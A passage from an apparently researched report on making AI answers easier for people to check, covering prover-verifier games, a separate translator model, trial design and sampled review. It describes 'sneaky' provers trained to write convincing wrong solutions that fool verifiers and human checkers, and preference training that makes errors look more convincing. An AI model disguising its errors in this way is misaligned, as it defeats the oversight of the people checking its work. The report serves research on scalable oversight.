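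They also proved that it matters which player commits to its strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier could use any informative message to recognise the "no" cases. If the verifier commits first, it needs a rule that still works after the prover has adapted to it. If the verifier also chooses its rule before it receives the question, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the sound and complete ways of checking.

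### The rounds, step by step

Kirchner and colleagues built a version for arithmetic solutions in ordinary prose. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and for the main results the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. The researchers split problems with known answers into two halves, one for each model, and repeated these steps:

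1. Train the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover.
2. Train the prover in two roles, which a prompt assigns at random. The helpful prover earns its reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models to their starting state, and begin the next round.

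A trick that fooled the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The exact reward uses v, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch of solutions the prover wrote for that problem in the same role.

| Role and solution | v above 0 | v at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right | +v | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong | −v | −1 |
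| Sneaky, wrong | +v | −1 |
| Sneaky, right | −v | −1 |

This reward puts being convincing ahead of being right. A helpful prover loses a full point for a right solution that scores just below average, but almost nothing for a wrong one that scores just above it. Kirchner and colleagues chose it after a reward that put correctness first worked less well. With that earlier reward, the two roles wrote in recognisably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to tell the roles apart instead of checking the arithmetic.

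Completeness here means that the helpful prover always writes a right solution and the verifier accepts it. This is stricter than the usual definition because the prover must also solve every problem. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Neither holds exactly for real models, so the researchers measured how long a new sneaky prover had to train before its wrong solutions scored as highly as right ones. This generally took longer in later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. These tests can't cover every possible attack, so they show resistance to a certain amount of effort but don't prove soundness.

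The verifier's size also affected the results. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced rambling text. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They also say poor settings might explain both failures.

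### What the human checkers could judge

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds, the checkers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from the untrained model, although the prover now solved many more problems. The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not deliberate tricks.

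A separate pilot study included the sneaky prover's solutions. Checkers still judged these fairly well, but their accuracy fell over the rounds as the flaws became subtler. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed.

If the trend is real, the game trains a model to mislead people as well as to help them. The same model plays both roles, with only the prompt changed, so a company that released the helpful prover would also be releasing a model trained to hide errors. The sneaky solutions could still be used to train models that look for flaws.

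### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. This 20-point drop is the legibility tax, and it means the error rate, p, doubles from 20% to 40%.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how good the checkers are. Suppose they misjudge twice as many of the less legible solutions, in line with OpenAI's "nearly twice", and that they misjudge right and wrong solutions equally often. If they misjudge 10% of the legible solutions and 20% of the others, then out of 100 problems:

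| | Legible model | Model trained only for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions, accepted | 54 of 60 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong solutions, accepted | 4 of 40 | 4 of 20 |

The same number of errors gets past the checkers with both models, but the legible model supplies ten fewer usable answers. The models perform equally well if the checkers' error rates are 20% and 40%, and the legible model does better only if those rates are higher. Its solutions are also quicker to check, but more of them need replacing. On these assumptions, the loss of usable answers is too large for a team with competent checkers unless their time is expensive.

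The measured loss of accuracy may be larger than necessary, because Kirchner and colleagues' prover had to find the answer and present it clearly in the same text. They suggest that a second model could present the answer instead.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee first trained a solver to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that it is easier to check. The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it is rewarded when its rewrite convinces the verifier and keeps the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it is given the true answer and rewarded for arguing convincingly for a different one.

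These were the results on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so their accuracies had to be almost the same. That removes the tax, but it doesn't show that the rewritten solutions are easier to check. The 22.3% may also understate how well the older method can do. In this version, the prover had to write its finished solution without doing rough work first, and Kim and Lee say this could be another reason for its low score.

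They call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. A program can test that automatically, whereas comparing two arguments would need another judge. But the condition doesn't limit how the translation can change the reasoning. In one of their published examples, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42, and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's version gives the 42 and the 126, leaves out the addition, and states "Answer: 168".

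This solution passes the faithfulness test, but the reader has to supply the missing step. The sneaky translator's solution to the same problem has almost the same two steps and gives the answer 126. A checker who looked only at whether the steps led to the stated answer would find the sneaky solution more convincing. The example shows that a solution can become shorter and keep the right answer while getting harder to check, though one example doesn't show how common this is.

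A further difficulty is that 43% of the solver's answers on this test were wrong. In the theoretical game, the faithful translator is rewarded in the same way for wrong answers as for right ones, so it has an incentive to make errors convincing. In practice, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that when the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above the batch average loses v points, where v is now measured in standard deviations. But a translation that scores below average still loses 2, and with batches of four, v can never reach 2. The training therefore still penalises a fairly convincing version of a wrong answer less than an unconvincing one.

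The experiment used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, as both solver and translator, and a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model as verifier. It used one dataset and no human checkers. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but nobody has measured whether people judge these solutions more accurately. Developers also have to train the translator, and it raises s by adding a second pass of writing to every answer.

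### From a small model to a person

The helpful prover's solutions probably suited both a small model and a hurried person because both may benefit from explicit steps. But the model and the person don't make the same mistakes. The verifier gave a high score to a sneaky prover's solution to a problem that involved counting the days from 1 November to 28 February. The solution claimed that November has 11 days, subtracted 11 from 28, and got 14. Almost any adult would notice the error. Another high-scoring solution worked out how much paint three rooms needed and gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, when it is about 2.9, so the rooms would seem to need four cans instead of three. A person with 45 seconds and no calculator could easily miss that.

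A verifier can also become harder to fool without any benefit to people. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version without assigned roles, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score. The verifier improved somewhat over the rounds, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This result comes from the same flawed pilot as the sneaky solutions, so it is only a hint that the roles matter.

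The human evidence is also limited to short arithmetic problems under strict time pressure. Someone with ten minutes and a calculator might gain less from legible solutions, because they could work through a messy one. Legibility might help more with longer work, such as a legal argument or a large program, but a small verifier might be unable to follow that work at all. A team that wants to use this method should therefore test its solutions, including some with deliberate errors, on the people who will check them, because a rising verifier score doesn't guarantee that people will find the solutions easier to check.

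### Tasks without known answers

The game requires known answers during training, because they determine which solutions count as right and which role earns a reward. After training, the model can write solutions to new problems whose answers nobody knows. The method therefore suits subjects where known answers are available for training, such as school mathematics and perhaps programming problems with thorough tests, though Kirchner and colleagues tried it only on mathematics.

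A policy recommendation or literature review may have no agreed answer to train on. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many kinds of problem with known answers would also write legibly about other subjects, but their experiment used only one kind of problem and could not test this. Even if the clear style carried over, the verifier's ability to spot errors might not. A recommendation could then be laid out as clearly as a checked arithmetic solution, with no verifier trained to find its flaws. Some judgements also have no useful written justification. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain in words that someone else could check.

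Without known answers, developers would probably have to use human approval as the reward, which carries the risks that Wen and colleagues describe. The failed replication suggests some precautions. Both the model in training and the people or models that supply the reward need to see the source material. Developers should also keep a set of questions with known answers out of training and track the model's accuracy on it. If approval rises while accuracy stays flat, the model is probably just becoming more persuasive.

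## Measuring whether added structure saves effort

A team can run a trial to find out whether added structure, from training or just from a prompt, beats the answer-only baseline. For example, a hypothetical health authority might want to know whether linking every figure to its source would save its managers effort when they read model-written summaries like the one about Northgate Clinic.

### A trial, step by step

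1. Fix the decision. Here, managers decide whether a summary can go to the board unchanged. The authority also settles in advance what counts as a wrong summary.
2. Keep the content the same. The authority generates each summary once and shows it with the links either visible or hidden, because a difference in wording could otherwise explain the result. It measures the error rate, p, and the production cost, s, separately, by running the model with and without the request for links on cases with known answers.
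3. Assign the versions at random. Every manager sees both versions, but nobody sees the same summary twice, since the first reading could give the errors away.
4. Include correct summaries, and keep errors about as common as in normal use. Without correct summaries there is no way to measure false alarms. People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so a trial full of errors can overstate the detection rate.
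5. Plant some errors that the links expose and some that they don't, and note where each one is.
6. Time everything up to the final decision, including opening sources, reading any specification and repairing broken links.
7. Record whether the manager accepted each summary and, if not, what they thought was wrong and where. This gives the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the localisation rate.
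8. Put the results into the cost formula, along with the setup cost and the number of summaries the authority expects to produce.

In their comparison of reasoning formats, Lim and colleagues also rotated the planted errors among participants, so that each format appeared both with and without errors.

Timing should ideally continue after the decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reanalysed an experiment by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 software tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. With AI allowed, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task fixing work that a reviewer had sent back, compared with 9.7 minutes without it. That difference could be due to chance, but timing that stopped at submission would have missed it.

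### Which errors to plant

The choice of planted errors can determine the result, and may have done so in the SymGen trial, where every error was a swapped reference. The size of the errors also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

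An error that almost nobody finds in either version of an output can't show which version is better. Before its main study, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of error on 21 people. Six found a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only one found a recommendation that misreported its source, so the main study used only the first kind. A team whose model often misreports sources should still include such errors, because a very low detection rate is worth knowing.

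Omissions are easy to forget when planting errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reading AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

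For the clinic summaries, the authority could insert a figure from the wrong year, add an unsupported conclusion about the reminders, and leave out the fall in total appointments. A link would expose only the first of these errors. The authority would then need to weight the detection rate for each kind of error by how often that kind occurs. If links raise detection of wrong figures from 50% to 90%, and wrong figures are a fifth of all errors, the overall detection rate rises by only 8 percentage points.

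### What counts as catching an error

A reader can reject a wrong output for reasons unrelated to the error. In the main study by Zheng and colleagues, one group asked for changes to 61% of the faulty responses but described the planted error in only 38% of them. Many of the other requests were about personal taste. Counting every rejection as a detection would have greatly overstated how many errors people found.

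Noticing an error doesn't always change the decision. The experts in *EduPanel* gave much lower agreement scores to planted wrong AI ratings than to correct ones, but they revised their own ratings after only 21% of the wrong ratings, compared with 17% of the correct ones. So a trial needs to record the final decision and the reason for it separately.

### How many judgements

Checking times are skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones, so it is usual to analyse their logarithms. A 20% reduction in time is a change of ln 0.8, or −0.223, on this scale. The number of independent judgements needed for each version is

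n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of log checking time and δ is the change to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a trial of two equally fast versions would report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real reduction of this size. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.223, n is about 79.

That assumes 79 different people. Judgements by the same person tend to take similar amounts of time, because some people read faster than others. If each person uses only one version and supplies m judgements, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in log time that comes from differences between people. With ten judgements each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each version needs about 292 judgements, or 30 people. Fewer are enough if everyone uses both versions,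 as in the procedure above, because each person's usual speed then largely cancels out.

Analysts who treat tasks by the same worker as independent get error margins that are too narrow. When Lijo simulated this mistake with 16 workers, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time.

A standard deviation of 0.5 may also be too low. Zhou and colleagues' reported means and standard deviations for four explanation formats imply values of about 0.56 to 0.64, assuming the times are skewed in the usual way. METR's data gave 0.60 without AI and 0.66 with it. At these values, each version needs about 100 to 140 independent judgements. With a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting a smaller reduction of 10% would take around 500 judgements per version. That is about the gap between plain text and the graph in Zhou and colleagues' study.

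Small trials can leave even large differences uncertain. *VERA* (2026) tested a dashboard for assessing AI systems with ten people. The median time per question was 56 seconds with the raw files and 30 with the dashboard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The individual results suggest that people who could already read the raw files got faster, while people who had scored zero got more answers right, so an average over both groups would describe neither well.

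Measuring detection takes more judgements than measuring time. A trial needs about 350 wrong outputs per version to show a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 60%. If one output in ten is wrong, that means about 3,500 judgements per version. Most teams can't collect that many, so they might measure time in one run with a realistic share of errors, and detection in another with a much higher share. The second run will probably overstate the detection rates for both versions, but it can still show which version has the higher rate. A trial designed only to measure time can easily miss a fall in detection, as the SymGen trial could have.

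### From minutes to a decision

The cost formula uses the average time in minutes, which an analysis of logarithms doesn't give directly. In METR's experiment, the typical task took 19% longer with AI allowed, but total hours rose by 24%, according to Lijo's calculations. The two figures differ mainly because times varied more with AI. The 24% figure is the one to use for c because it describes the wage bill.

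If a structure saves time but lets more errors through, a team can calculate how much time a missed error would have to waste to cancel the savings. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost, and it equals the time saved per output divided by the number of extra missed errors per output. In the earlier example, the structured format saved 3.5 minutes per answer before setup, and a tenth of the answers were wrong. If the format also cut detection from 70% to 60%, one extra error would get through per 100 answers. The break-even cost would then be 3.5 ÷ 0.01, or 350 minutes. Each missed error wasted only 120 minutes, so the format would still save time overall if it were used for enough answers to make up for setup.

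The same calculation can show that an apparent success is a failure. Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using the AI on this task was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

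When the change in detection is uncertain, the team should repeat the calculation with the worst plausible value. If the trial can't rule out a 20-point fall in detection, the break-even point in the first example drops to 175 minutes.

### The balanced verifiability score

If most outputs are right, readers can score well without checking anything. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that corrects for this. A justification here is the reasoning or explanation a model shows with its answer. Raters first judge each answer without the justification, and these judgements sort the answers into four groups. Raters who see the justification then judge the answers, and the score is their average accuracy over the four groups, weighted equally.

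Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the raters accept everything when they see the justification. Their raw accuracy is 90%, but their balanced score is 0.5:

| Answer | Judgement without the justification | Accuracy with it, if raters accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 100% |
| Right | Incorrect | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 0% |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0% |
| Average | | 50% |

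A rater who ignores the justification and repeats the first judgement also scores 0.5, because that judgement was correct in two of the four groups. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justification helped. If raters are right 80% of the time and their mistakes on each attempt are independent, they would score 0.8 on a second look without any justification. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a justification than for judging one alone.

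Zhu and colleagues tested justifications on 19 undergraduates, using 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with a justification. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it could easily be due to chance. These students had passed a mathematics test to take part and could judge most answers unaided, so the justifications had little room to improve their accuracy. The platform recorded response times, but Zhu and colleagues don't compare them, so the justifications may still have saved effort.

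The other results come from three language models acting as raters. Zhu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the models agreed with the students. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With justifications, kappa was 0.50. Without them, it was 0.48 if the models could reason first and 0.07 if they had to answer at once. Zhu and colleagues call the agreement high, but values around 0.5 are usually considered moderate. A team could use model raters to compare drafts of a format cheaply, but this wouldn't replace a trial with readers.

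Zhu and colleagues compared two small models on four sets of questions before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer that raters prefer. The balanced score fell on grade-school mathematics for both models and rose in the other six comparisons. After preference training, raters who saw the justification accepted more of the right answers they had rejected without it, but caught fewer of the wrong answers they had caught without it. Both changes appeared in all eight comparisons. The drop in wrong answers caught was between 2 and 6 percentage points, which fits the paper's explanation that more fluent writing makes wrong answers look more convincing. But the training also made the models more accurate, so the errors that remained may have been on harder questions.

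Stronger models often scored lower as well. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and had a balanced score of 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90% of the time on competition mathematics and still had the highest balanced score. The strongest models' scores are also based on very few errors, since a model that is right 96% of the time on 200 questions gets only about eight wrong. None of these models is current, so a team should measure the score for its own model.

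### What raised the score

Zhu and colleagues found two ways of rewriting justifications that raised the score. In reflect-and-rephrase, which is for mathematics, a model compares the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps, leaving the final answer unchanged. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 for each of three small models on two sets of problems. It didn't work reliably on factual questions, probably because comparing attempts can't reveal an error that they all contain.

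For factual questions, oracle-rephrase lists the claims in the justification, has a stronger model judge each one, and adds a visible note to any claim the stronger model rejects or can't verify. It raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Much of the gain presumably comes from the stronger model's verdicts, so a team with access to that model might do just as well by using it to answer the question or reject the output. Both methods add model calls to every answer.

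Changing only the presentation, whether by numbering the steps, making the style more formal or shortening the wording, lowered the score on grade-school mathematics for every model tested. Making the less certain answers sound less certain added almost nothing, because the models' confidence didn't reliably predict which answers were wrong. The interactive formats in Zhou and colleagues' study did help people, perhaps because a person can lose their place or forget a number, while a model rater has the whole text available at once. Model ratings may therefore not reflect the benefits of a better layout, and they can't show how many minutes it would save a person.

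### Measures that can mislead

The clearest example of misleading measures comes from a study of clarifying questions rather than checkable formats. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two in three responses broke a stated requirement, for example by offering delivery in two weeks when the user needed the lock within one week.

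| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Confidence in using it unchanged, out of 100 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were faster, more confident and more satisfied, but no better at telling good responses from bad ones. They accepted more of both. Averaging the share of correct responses accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected gives 61% without the questions and 62% with them. A team that measured only speed, confidence and satisfaction would have missed this and called the feature a success. People who answered questions were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in a part it hadn't (43%).

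Links, proofs and tidy layouts could have the same effect by giving readers the impression that somebody has already checked the details. Measuring only how long readers take wouldn't reveal this.

Several other convenient measures have similar problems:

- Stated preference. In Lim and colleagues' study, the most popular format was not the one in which readers located the most errors.
- Format validity. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Llama model gave an invalid response in 14% of cases when it had to answer in codes and 8% when it could use the names of the labels. A trial should count invalid outputs separately from wrong answers, or a formatting problem will look like a reasoning problem.
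- Pass rates. These rise when the model improves, but also when the checks get weaker.
- Volume of accepted work, such as the number of merged pull requests. This can go up because reviewers have stopped reading.

### What people do outside a trial

People in a trial know they are being watched, so a team also needs to know how much people check in ordinary use. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a collaboration between Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

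Some people checked because they had seen mistakes before, the subject was important, or they would be embarrassed to pass on an error. Others didn't check because they trusted the AI, used it only for unimportant things, or thought checking defeated the purpose of using it. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote.

These figures look much higher than the rates in behavioural studies, such as the experiment in which people checked the citations on about 10% of answers. But both can be right, because the survey figures are shares of people who check sometimes and the experiment's figure is a share of individual answers. People may also exaggerate how careful they are. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. As Kelley and colleagues point out, this rule fails when an error is hard to spot, and a well-organised format could make errors look less suspicious.

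A quarter of the respondents said they compared AI output with other sources, often by using a search engine. An AI product's logs usually wouldn't record this, because it happens in another window or in a conversation with a colleague. Logs can record how long an output stayed on the screen, whether anyone opened a source, and whether somebody edited or later reversed the result, but not whether the person was reading or whether an accepted output was right. In Zheng and colleagues' study, logs alone would have recorded shorter reviews and fewer requests for changes, which better outputs would also produce.

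Logs are still useful for spotting changes. If review time falls by half after a format change, or a reviewer hasn't rejected anything for a month, someone should thoroughly check a random sample of the accepted outputs.

### Checking only some outputs

A team should also compare checking with not checking at all. In the earlier estimate, one plain-text answer in ten was wrong and each missed error led to 120 minutes of lost time. Accepting every answer unread would take an average of 12 minutes per answer, compared with 14.05 minutes when every answer was checked. The structured format reduced the total to 10.55 minutes before setup, so its main benefit was to make checking worthwhile. With these figures, checking saves time only if a plain-text answer has more than about a 12% chance of being wrong, or a structured answer more than about 8%.

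It therefore makes sense to focus limited checking effort on the outputs most likely to be wrong. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores every response with a low-effort checker. The system accepts responses with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to a reliable check that takes more effort. It adjusts the two cut-offs as results from the second check come in.

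Hajihashemi and Shen built their algorithm for choosing among cheap checkers on this method, and set the targets for false accepts and false rejects at 20% each. On a set of mathematics problems, their system used the expensive check for about 20% of responses, and its total cost was 31% of that of using the expensive check for every response. It accepted 16% of the wrong responses, while the earlier method accepted 58% with one cheap checker and 77% with the other. The expensive check for these problems was itself a model, GPT-4o, so the true error rates may differ somewhat.

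A checker can direct reviewers only to errors it can detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food-assistance programme, with an AI system flagging cases for staff. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 27 when staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

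A team should set aside part of the budget for checking a random sample of accepted outputs, so that it can estimate how many errors the checker misses. Suppose a checker accepts 920 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 80, of which 60 prove to be wrong. Reviewers check a random 92 of the accepted outputs and find two errors, which suggests about 20 errors among all 920. The checker then caught 60 of roughly 80 errors, a detection rate of 75%. The estimate is rough, because two errors in a sample of 92 are compatible with anything from 2 to 70 errors among the 920, which puts the detection rate between about 46% and 96%. If reviewers had picked suspicious-looking outputs instead of a random sample, they couldn't have made this estimate.

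A team can also use random samples to tell when it is safe to stop checking. Lijo gives the standard rule that a team can be 95% confident the error rate is below q after checking about 3/q outputs in a row without finding an error. For an error rate below 1%, that is about 300 outputs. They have to be the same kind of output the team plans to stop checking, and the count starts again when the model changes.

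### Signs that a structure should be dropped

The strongest reason to drop a structure is a trial in which the harm from the additional errors readers miss outweighs the time they save, even if they like the format.

Low use of the format is another warning sign, but the team could try assigning someone to do the checking before dropping it. If readers do use the structure but have to redo the original task to check it, there is less hope for the format.

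A team should also reconsider the added structure if the checker raises so many false alarms that readers routinely override it, or if the task changes too often for the structure to save more effort than it took to set up.

Added structure can also stay in place after the errors it was built to catch have stopped occurring. In one of Lijo's experiments, a small model drafted financial briefs and a larger one reviewed them. The review corrected nothing in 20 briefs, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone. The small model had made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which is enough to be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 2%. Checking was worthwhile in that setting only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the team could have stopped reviewing briefs of that kind.
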